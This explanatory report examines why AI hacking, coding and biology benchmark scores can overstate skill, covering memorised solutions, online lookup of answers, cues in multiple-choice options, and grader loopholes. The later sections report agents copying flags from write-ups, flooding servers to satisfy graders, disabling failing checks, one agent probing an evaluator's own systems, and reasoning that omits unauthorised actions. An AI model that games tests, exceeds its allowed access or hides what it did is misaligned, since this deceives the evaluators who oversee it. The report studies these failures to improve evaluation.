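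A model that doesn't remember the flag may still remember the method. For example, a model that had read a write-up of the Cybench website that failed to check the type of its input might recall only that flaw, then carry out the attack itself. Its log would look as if it had also found the flaw itself. Some of what it learned may be useful elsewhere, since checking how a site handles input types is sensible on any site. Its score is inflated to the extent that it would not have thought to check this on an unfamiliar site.

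Recall is sometimes easy to spot. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) recount a finding about Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the developers of EnIGMA, a hacking agent. The model sometimes wrote a whole session in one reply, including the commands and the computer's supposed responses, without running anything. Occasionally the invented session contained the real flag. On InterCode-CTF, an older set of puzzles, 38.4% of the model's runs showed this behaviour, and the rate of leaked solutions was 14.1%. Peng and colleagues regard it mainly as a breakdown on difficult tasks and an unreliable way to solve them.

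Finding test questions in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite audits in which developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3, and over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. But a model may retain nothing from a question that appeared once in its training data. Testing with new questions gives a better estimate of the effect. For GSM8K, some model families' accuracy fell by up to 13% on unpublished problems, a substantial loss but far smaller than one might expect from the audits.

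### Looking up the answer during the test

Test-time lookup requires internet access, but the model doesn't need to have seen the answers in training. A model trained in 2024 can find a write-up posted in 2026, so using a benchmark newer than the model keeps the answers out of its training data but doesn't prevent lookup. Cutting off internet access prevents lookup, but the model can still recall any answers it learned in training.

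Lookup is also easier to detect, since the agent has to issue a command to fetch the page and the command appears in its log. An evaluator who keeps only the final scores will miss the lookup. US government evaluators have reviewed agent logs for this kind of behaviour.

### The CTFusion experiments

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports the most direct published test of both problems in hacking benchmarks. The researchers tested three models, each with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The old tasks were 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. For fresh tasks, they entered the agents in five live online competitions in July and August 2025, before any benchmark contained the tasks.

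All the agents competed as one team. Software between them and the competition server passed on only the first correct flag for each task, so the agents barely affected the human rankings. Each task still appeared unsolved to an agent until that agent solved it. On both old and live tasks, an agent had up to three attempts per task, at about $3 each, and the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

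| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |

The averages are 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the new ones, and every combination did at least twice as well on the old tasks. Contamination is a credible explanation, because the earliest training data cutoff among the models was April 2024, and by then all the old competitions were over and many of their solutions were public.

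But the live tasks may simply have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and votes by players. The average weight was 31.6 for the old events and 39.6 for the live ones. Lee and colleagues consider the two sets broadly comparable, but by this rough measure the live events were harder on average. Two live events, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, account for the difference, since the other three have weights of about 25, below the average for the old events.

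SekaiCTF was so hard that only one of the six combinations made the ranking. The published percentages imply 176 live tasks, 37 of them from SekaiCTF. Even if we drop those 37 tasks but keep every live success, including any from SekaiCTF, the live average rises to only 7.9%, little more than half of 14.4%. SekaiCTF alone therefore can't explain the gap, although harder tasks in the other four events might explain part of it. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate difficulty from contamination, and call their analysis suggestive.

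The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would somewhat reassure a reader who only wants to know which model is best, though the live averages are so close that the order could be luck. It doesn't help an analyst with a score-to-harm mapping, who needs the score itself to keep the same meaning.

### What the agent did with a search engine

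In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old tasks. Its success rate across the three models rose from 12.59% (68 of 540 tasks) to 24.07% (130 of 540).

They then went through the logs and found 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63, the agent copied a flag from a web page or file, and in the other eight it found a write-up and followed it. For a task named "Insayne", the agent read the benchmark's documentation, installed the benchmark's software package and printed the flag from it, so it never had to analyse the program it was supposed to attack.

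The 71 lookups are close to the 62 extra solves, so lookup may explain most of the gain. The comparison is rough because some lookups may have been on tasks the agent would have solved anyway, and several may have concerned the same task.

The agent's instructions also said that its plan must begin with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this by noting that human players search the web too, and they have a point. On one task, the agent looked up common types of puzzle, then inspected the program and worked out that it would jump to any address a user typed in. It entered the address of a function that displayed the flag. That was a legitimate use of search, although the ordinary D-CIPHER solved the same task without it. But a player in a live competition usually can't find the answer to their puzzle online, whereas an agent working on an old puzzle often can. The experiment shows what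 happens when an agent searches and the answers are online, but not how often an agent would look for answers without being told to search.

### What happened when the agent was told not to remember

To estimate the effect of memory, Lee and colleagues returned to the ordinary D-CIPHER and told the agent to rely on its own reasoning, with the instruction "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the original Claude model was no longer available. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. Lee and colleagues infer that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success on the benchmark probably comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

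This inference is weaker than the others. The instruction was meant to let the agent keep using general security knowledge, but an agent could easily take it to forbid that too, since nearly everything a language model knows about hacking comes from pre-training. In that case, some of the lost solves were legitimate. The instruction could also block too little, because a model can't reliably tell whether an idea came from reasoning or from a write-up it once read, and so may keep using remembered solutions. Giving agents the same instruction in a live competition, where they have no solutions to remember, would help settle this. If it reduced their success there too, it must be suppressing legitimate knowledge.

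The drop could also be chance. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples, the pooled success rate is 84/720, or 11.7%, and

*z* = (49/360 − 35/360) / √(0.117 × 0.883 × 2/360) ≈ 1.6.

Researchers conventionally look for a *z* of about 2 before they rule out chance, so this falls short. A task-by-task comparison would be better, because both versions of the agent faced the same puzzles. The paired test is *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of tasks that only the ordinary version solved and *c* is the number that only the restricted version solved. We know that *b* − *c* is 14, but not *b* or *c* individually. If the restricted version solved no tasks that the ordinary version missed, *z* is 3.7, which would be strong evidence. If the two versions solved entirely different tasks, *z* is 1.5.

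All three models were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026, and the best of the six combinations solved fewer than a fifth of the old tasks. The ratio of roughly two to one therefore doesn't justify halving a current model's score. A much stronger model might be able to solve nearly all the old tasks without remembered answers, in which case memory would add little to its score, or it might remember more of the answers. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score is consistent with either possibility.

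At least one survey, by He and colleagues, has already confused lookup with memorization. In CTFusion, Lee and colleagues recorded 71 lookups by the agent with web search. In a separate experiment, they changed only an instruction and saw a 29% drop in success. A table in the survey wrongly combines these results, reporting 71 "memorization events" and a 29% drop in success after their removal. Readers of the survey might conclude that a newer benchmark would solve the problem, but the obvious remedy for those 71 cases is to block access to the solutions.

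### SWE-bench Verified

Stronger evidence of memorisation comes from SWE-bench Verified, the programming test. Its 500 tasks are problems that volunteers have already fixed in public software. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass a set of hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these, a task involving the Django software, required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

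OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the task and the official fix, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the models revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the changed code.

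This leaves little doubt that the models had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but it did not publish the size of the effect or the share of the 500 tasks that each model had memorized. So we can't work out how many points memorization added to their scores.

Faulty tests increased the advantage of having seen the answers. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions that did not use a particular name or design. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce that name or design, which programming skill alone would produce only by chance. If those 82 tasks cannot be solved without exposure to the fixes, a model without that exposure would score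 at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI dropped the test because further gains at that level would increasingly have to come from exposure.

The Django example also shows why removing the benchmark from the training data may not be enough. The model seems to have learned about "edit_only" from Django's own history, which any developer of a programming model would want to include.

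OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, mainly because of unclear instructions and poor tests, problems that can make a benchmark a bad measure even when it has little contamination.

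### Searching the training data for overlap

Developers can look for test questions in their training data before they train. For Beam, an open-weight model, the company Reflection broke each test item into 13-grams, which are runs of 13 consecutive tokens. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains, it then calculated

overlap = (distinct 13-grams of the test item that also occur in the document) / (distinct 13-grams of the test item)

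and removed any training document with an overlap of 30% or more. Dividing by the length of the test item, and not of the document, means that the search can find a short question inside a very long web page.

A question of 60 tokens has 48 runs of 13. A document reaches the threshold if it contains at least 15 of them, as it would if it copied 27 tokens in a row. But changing every thirteenth token, four in all, would leave no matching run, and the question would still read much the same. The search also misses translations and write-ups that explain a solution without quoting the task. It can't match pictures either, and two thirds of VCT questions include one. Lowering the threshold catches more copies but also discards more uncontaminated text.

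Rewriting has become a bigger gap in contamination checks because developers now do so much of it. A check for 13 matching tokens in a row can miss an answer in a rewritten passage. Reflection, for example, used other models to turn source material into new tasks, tutorials and discussions for a later stage of Beam's training.

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) took more care than most to avoid contamination when they trained the two cybersecurity models described in *MiST*. They used a 13-gram filter, deleted the public vulnerability records on which some test questions were based, and avoided multiple-choice formats in their synthetic training text. These controls applied only to the data they added. Both models started from versions of Qwen, which Alibaba had already trained, and a Qwen model also generated the synthetic text. If the benchmarks were in Qwen's training data, some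 of the answers could have carried over to the new models.

Outsiders usually can't run an overlap search, because companies seldom release their training data. They can prompt the finished model instead, as OpenAI did. If the model reproduces a solution, that can prove it was exposed to the solution in training, but a model that reproduces nothing may still have learned the solution's approach that way.

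### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary string, is distinctive text that a benchmark's creators insert in its files. Developers can delete every document that contains it from their training data, and anyone can check whether a finished model can complete it.

According to Peng and colleagues, the security company XBOW commissioned 104 original web-hacking tasks from professional testers, kept them confidential until release, and included a marker string issued by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

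A canary string protects only the files that contain it. A player who writes a blog post about a task has no reason to copy the string, and someone who converts a benchmark to a new format may remove it. Even when the string is present, it works only if developers choose to filter for it. Checking whether a model knows the string is also an unreliable way to tell whether it has seen the tasks, because it may have seen them without learning the string, or learned the string from another benchmark that uses the same one. The string also doesn't stop an agent from looking up an answer online.

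### Keeping the tests private

The surest way to keep answers out of training data is not to publish them. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this makes the results harder for outsiders to verify. A bad question may also stay in the benchmark longer if few people see it. Even unpublished questions are not completely private, because when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them.

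Replacing the tasks regularly avoids some contamination, and live competitions are an extreme version of this. But scores from different years then refer to different tasks. That makes it harder to map scores to harm, because the experts in the malware study gave their estimates for five particular Cybench puzzles. Cybench drew on what were then recent competitions, from 2022 to 2024, to limit contamination. The training data for models built in 2026 may include material about all of them, so choosing recent tasks delays the problem by a few years at most. Evaluators can still use dates to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff.

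Others disguise the tasks. The developers of CHECKMATE, another hacking agent, removed identifying names from the 120 vulnerable systems they tested it on. This stops a model from recognising a system by name, but the model may still recognise the flaw.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more radical step, which is to withhold the questions and publish only certain intermediate values that a language model computes from them. A model needs only these values to answer a question, whereas training requires the text itself. This remains a proposal. The values are specific to one model, so evaluators would need a way to translate them for others. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking tasks, in which an agent has to open files and interact with a running system. Finally, a model that can answer a question from these values might also be able to repeat the question in plain words.

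### Have the VCT questions leaked?

WMDP is public, so any model trained on web data since 2024 could have seen it. VCT is much better protected because its questions came from virologists' laboratory experience, not from the web, so a model would probably need to see the questions themselves to gain an unfair advantage.

Access is limited, but Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. People have also taken the test in studies. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used VCT along with other biology benchmarks, agreed not to share the questions.

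There appears to be no published evidence that VCT questions have leaked into training data or onto the web. That is only mildly reassuring, because only the companies can search their training data, and a small leak could easily go unnoticed. For now, the evidence that contamination inflates scores is much stronger for old hacking puzzles than for VCT.

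## Correct answers without the skill: answer patterns and grader loopholes

A model can score points without the skill being tested, even on a benchmark it has never seen. Automatic graders check only the end result, such as which letter the model picked, whether it submitted the right flag, or whether a server is still running. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can use cues in the options or format to pick the right answer, which is called answer-pattern exploitation. An agent can use a grader loophole, a way to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the intended task.

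### Answering with the question hidden

Researchers look for answer-pattern exploitation with a choice-only test, in which they hide the question and show the model only the options. Here is an invented example:

- A. It makes the bread taste sweeter.
- B. It lets the dough expand along a chosen line, so that the crust does not burst somewhere else.
- C. It kills the yeast.
- D. It cools the oven.

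Most people would pick B, which is correct. The hidden question is why bakers cut the top of a loaf before baking it. Someone might pick B just because it is the longest and most carefully worded option, as correct answers often are. Someone else might rule out C and D, or guess from the options what the question was. This second person knows something about baking but hasn't shown that they could answer the question without the options.

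A choice-only score well above chance means that the options contain clues to the correct answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reported the first choice-only results for language models prompted with a few examples and given no special training. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Larger models also tended to score higher.

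Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by a language model, it scored 41% against a chance level of 10%. Trying to remove cues from the options doesn't always work. GoldenSwag's makers selected its questions from an older test partly to reduce this problem, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original.

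These figures come from a model trained to find cues, and a model that also sees the question may not use those cues. Without that training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the answer options.

Chandak and colleagues trace the problem to the multiple-choice format. To answer an open question, a model has to produce a correct answer itself, but a multiple-choice question supplies one along with several wrong answers, and the model only has to tell it from the rest. This is usually easier. It is also less like the dangerous use, because someone who asks a model for help with a weapon does not normally have a short list of answers that is sure to include the right one.

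### WMDP-Bio without the questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous biological knowledge out of models by filtering it from the training data. They used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models still knew, so they first had to find out how many points a model could get from the answer options alone.

In the choice-only test on all 1,273 questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Contamination probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

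All three models got the same 405 questions right, 32% of the total. Random guessing would produce about 20 such questions. Models with these scores whose successes were independent would share about 179 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273). The larger overlap means the models were responding to something in those particular sets of options, which could be either a cue or a fact they all knew.

O'Brien and colleagues called these 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust questions. They then tested their own models, this time showing them the questions. The strong filter removed every training document with at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage a classifier let some of the documents back in.

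| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's results on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, so one of the three figures in that row is slightly off.)

The strong filter, which took biology out of the training data, cut accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and 8.5 points on the robust ones. It should have made little difference on the shortcut questions if the unfiltered model had answered them purely from cues such as length. Knowledge of biology evidently helps with those questions too, and the three larger models probably used some when they chose from the answer options alone.

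The strong filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on both sets of questions, 24 of 48 points on the shortcut questions and 8.5 of 18 on the robust ones. The larger drop on the shortcut questions therefore does not show that they depend more on knowledge. Many of the 405 shortcut questions may be easy questions about well-known biology. Dropping them removes shortcuts but also makes the exam harder, so the robust score is not a pure measure of knowledge either.

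Even after strong filtering, the model scored 49% on the shortcut questions, about twice chance. Cues in the answer options, which the filtered model could still use, probably explain part of this score, and biology that the filter missed may explain some of it too. O'Brien and colleagues checked separately that the filtered models were not doing badly just because the exam format was unfamiliar.

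### Do option cues inflate the gains?

WMDP-Bio's answer options have contained cues to the correct answer since its release, so these cues make scores rise without the skill only if they account for more of later models' gains than of earlier models' gains.

O'Brien and colleagues' results for other small open models suggest that better use of cues did not drive the higher scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 20 points higher than their own unfiltered model on all questions, 21 points higher on the robust questions and 16 points higher on the shortcut questions. If better use of cues had driven the gain, accuracy should have risen most on the shortcut questions. Those scores had less room to rise, since Llama 3.1 reached 89%, but the 21-point gain on the robust questions is hard to attribute to cues. All these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and a model that reasons at length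 before answering might infer more from the answer options.

For interpreting a single score, the level matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and on the rest picks the right option with probability *g*. Its score is

*S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*S* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

A score of 55% implies that the model knows 40% of the answers if *g* is 25%, but only 10% if *g* is 50%, roughly what the three models scored on WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions. The estimates differ less at higher scores. For a score of 86%, the highest biology result in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, they are 81% and 72%. Option cues can therefore explain most of a middling score but not of a very high one. The lower estimates are probably too low, because choice-only scores partly reflect knowledge.

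Developers still compare results with random guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists WMDP chemistry scores from 58.6% to 78.2% and notes that all of them exceed 25%. A choice-only score would be a more demanding baseline, and *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends reporting one. The choice-only score for chemistry could be higher or lower than the 50–55% O'Brien and colleagues found for biology.

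### What models do with bare options

Models' written reasoning provides some evidence about how they choose answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three general benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, and longer reasoning added little.

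The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC questions by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as preferring the number 1.5 because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled some out, noticed what several had in common, or tried to guess the missing question and answer it. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Shallow cues were more common with wrong answers than with right ones.

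Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, even though they ran several checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its reasoning with more than 90% accuracy. Grade-school questions may also be easier to guess than specialist ones. Still, their findings fit the filtering results on WMDP-Bio, where biological knowledge mattered even on questions that models could answer from the options alone.

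An evaluator who deletes every question that a model can answer from the options will therefore throw out some good ones. Reading the model's reasoning can show which questions to repair. One ARC question about heat-producing reactions had four options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got it right.

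### Tests without a list of options

A more thorough remedy is to stop showing the options together. Chandak and colleagues compared ordinary multiple choice with three formats that do this. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark on which a program can reliably check written answers. The last column gives Scott's *π*, which measures how closely each format agrees with that check, problem by problem. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

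| Format | What the model has to do | Scott's *π* |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick one of the options | 0.26 |
| Cloze | Give the correct option a higher probability than the others, without seeing them listed | 0.07 |
| Verification | Judge each option separately, accept the correct one and reject all the others | 0.43 |
| Answer matching | Write its own answer, which a second model compares with the key | 0.97 or higher |

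O'Brien and colleagues used the cloze format for WMDP-Bio. They presented the question once with each option as its continuation. For an option of *n* tokens, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, they calculated

(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *Q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

and counted the option with the highest value as the model's answer. Dividing by *n* stops short options from winning merely because they contain fewer tokens. The researchers had to drop 197 questions that make sense only with the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

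Scores fell sharply, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropping from 72.4% on the standard exam to 46.3% on the cloze version. Cues may not explain the whole 26-point drop, because the cloze format also prevents the model from reasoning in writing, and the model might put the right answer in different words. These limits probably lower scores more in mathematics, where a model needs to work through several steps, than on WMDP, where many questions test recall. Still, the very poor agreement in the MATH experiment is a reason not to treat a cloze score as a true measure of a model's knowledge.

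The cloze version also changed which model scored higher. Tulu-3 8B scored about three points below Llama 3.1 on the standard exam but more than three points above it on the cloze version.

Verification makes guessing less likely to succeed, because a model that decides at random on each of four options has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right. Chandak and colleagues credit the format to the 2025 paper that introduced VCT. In their MATH experiment, verification and answer matching gave almost the same overall accuracy, about 50% and 52%, but verification often marked the wrong problems as solved.

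Answer matching did best by a wide margin, and even a very small model could do the matching. When Chandak and colleagues applied it to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models they tested, and the best model scored 60%. But over half of the questions in the benchmarks they converted were unsuitable because they were too vague without the options or had several correct answers. WMDP would probably lose many questions for the same reasons. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once, so answer matching could introduce its own grader loophole.

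Some biology tests never had answer options. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an xAI policy that lists one such test, BioLP-bench, alongside WMDP and VCT. In BioLP-bench, a model has to find a mistake that the test's makers put into a laboratory protocol and describe it in its own words. OpenAI used a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, on GPT-5.5 in 2026. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about an experiment that had gone wrong. OpenAI compares models against a baseline of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts who took the test. This design avoids answer options and makes contamination less likely, but the model still only has to write an answer.

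### Agents that satisfy the grader

Agents have more ways to get a correct result than exam-takers, because they can run code and often have internet access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old evaluation logs for cases in which an agent had succeeded in an unintended way. Hamin and Edelman published the results in late 2025 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, which includes looking up answers during the test as well as using grader loopholes. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong, and CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way.

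There were too many logs to read by hand. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the evaluators gave language models a list of known tricks for each benchmark, with examples, and had them score every log. People then checked each successful case the models flagged. The method can miss cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

CAISI found four Cybench runs in which an agent solved a task with the help of a solution it had found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the characters that the flags started with, and submitted what it found. Separately, agents found a flag that the evaluators had accidentally left in a configuration file.

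CVE-Bench had a more serious problem, because its grader doesn't check how an agent attacked the server. Its tasks require the agent to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a web application and prove it by causing some effect on the server, such as making it stop responding, but the grader checks only for the effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request crafted to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the grader counted this as a success. CAISI found similar cases with several models, often on the same few of the 15 tasks.

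Flooding a server is a real attack, but it requires no understanding of the vulnerability, and an agent that can do only this would not help someone steal data.

Unintended solutions accounted for at least 0.3% of all logs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, the rates were 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for tricks such as disabling a check that would have failed. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. The denominators include failed runs and runs by models that never cheated successfully, so the share of GPT-5's Cybench successes that came from lookup must be higher than 0.3%. Still, four cases are too few to explain a large rise in Cybench scores.

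Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in one analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from words in the task description, but none succeeded. Agents also edited their own copy of a target's source code to weaken its defences, which had no effect on the actual target.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating attempts more systematically on its own hacking tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the logs by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. Evaluators can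 therefore use the attempt rates to judge how much checking they need to do, but not to work out how much to subtract from a score.

Loopholes make scores rise without the skill only if models gain more from them as they improve. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal. But CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. That experiment measured how willing and able models are to find loopholes when nothing else works, whereas on normal tasks a more capable model has less need for them.

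Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some had considered whether an action would be cheating before taking it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

### Tracing each flag to its source

Looking for known tricks can miss a trick that nobody has thought of. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked instead for positive evidence that each flag came from an attack. Their method, CTF-Abacus, has four steps:

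1. Put everything the agent did, and everything the computer returned, in order of time.
2. Have a language model label each action with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting one.
3. Find the first action that really exploited the target, and the first place where the flag appeared.
4. Count the exploit as demonstrated if it came before the flag and the flag came from the target. Otherwise, record where the flag came from, with people reviewing every flag that first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

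The researchers applied this to 1,435 attempts by six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from Cybench and three other CTF benchmarks. All the models used the D-CIPHER agent program, with a limit of $3 per attempt, and together they recovered 1,056 flags. Some of the counts below are published, and the others are derived from the published percentages.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
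|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed to the agent, with no exploit demonstrated | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of recovered flags with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest-scoring benchmark. On Cybench, 31% of recovered flags had neither a demonstrated exploit nor a valid derivation. However, the models probably recovered only about 85 flags on Cybench, so that 31% amounts to fewer than 30 flags.

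Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they fit the flag counts only as percentage points. With 47 unusable runs excluded, the models recovered flags in about 76% of attempts and demonstrated an exploit in about 55%, a difference of around 20 points. The stricter count removed 27% of their successes.

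An agent can find a flag legitimately without demonstrating the exploit. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, human reviewers found that agents had derived 115 from information they had legitimately obtained, for example by working out the last step without running a program, and had recalled only nine from memory. In one reverse-engineering task, all six models reached the flag by valid reasoning without carrying out the expected attack. If we also accept the 115 derivations, 84% of the flags have adequate support and the overall success rate falls from 76% to 64%, a drop of about 12 points instead of 20.

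The 151 exposed flags mostly point to badly designed tasks. An agent that inspects a file and finds the flag in plain view has done nothing wrong, but its success is not evidence that it could have carried out the attack. Two agents can also get the same flag in different ways. Of the 196 tasks that at least one model solved, 40% had some solutions that demonstrated the skill and others that didn't, so an evaluator can't just sort tasks into good and bad ones.

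These results are compatible with CAISI's much lower rates, because most of the gap between CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench and the 31% here comes from what each group counted. CAISI counted confirmed cheating, whereas Milner and colleagues counted every flag that came without evidence of an exploit. Proven shortcuts are uncommon in both datasets, since Milner and colleagues' 17 recalled or looked-up flags come to only about 1.2% of attempts, much closer to CAISI's figure.

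Some shortcuts followed technical failures. On one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target and copied the flag from a write-up in the competition organisers' public code repository. In another task, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, then called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. In AISI's most extreme case, the task was misconfigured and impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

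The labels in CTF-Abacus are uncertain. Milner and colleagues used judge models from two companies and got similar results from both. Security researchers then checked a sample of 92 flags without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "demonstrated" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated" ones. Those percentages match 72 out of 77 and 13 out of 15, so the check on undemonstrated exploits probably covered only 15 cases.

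Checking also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. On individual benchmarks, it ranged from −0.06, which is almost no correlation, to 0.88 on Cybench. The corrections to the overall scores differed by at most about five points between models, so only models that originally scored within about five points of each other could swap places overall. The new ranking is therefore more a reason to ignore small score differences than a sign that some models' scores depended far more on shortcuts than others'.

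The corrections are similar in size across the six models, which is mildly reassuring for an analyst tracking scores over time, but all six are from the same generation. Finding out whether undemonstrated exploits have become more common since experts first attached probabilities to Cybench scores would require applying the same method to logs from 2024 and early 2025.

### Closing the loopholes

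Checking flags in this way is laborious, and Milner and colleagues found no easier substitute. A simple detector based on the command that first produced the flag raised an alarm for 28% of the demonstrated exploits and 29% of the unsupported flags, so it could not tell them apart. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or can happen to print an exposed flag, depending on what came before it.

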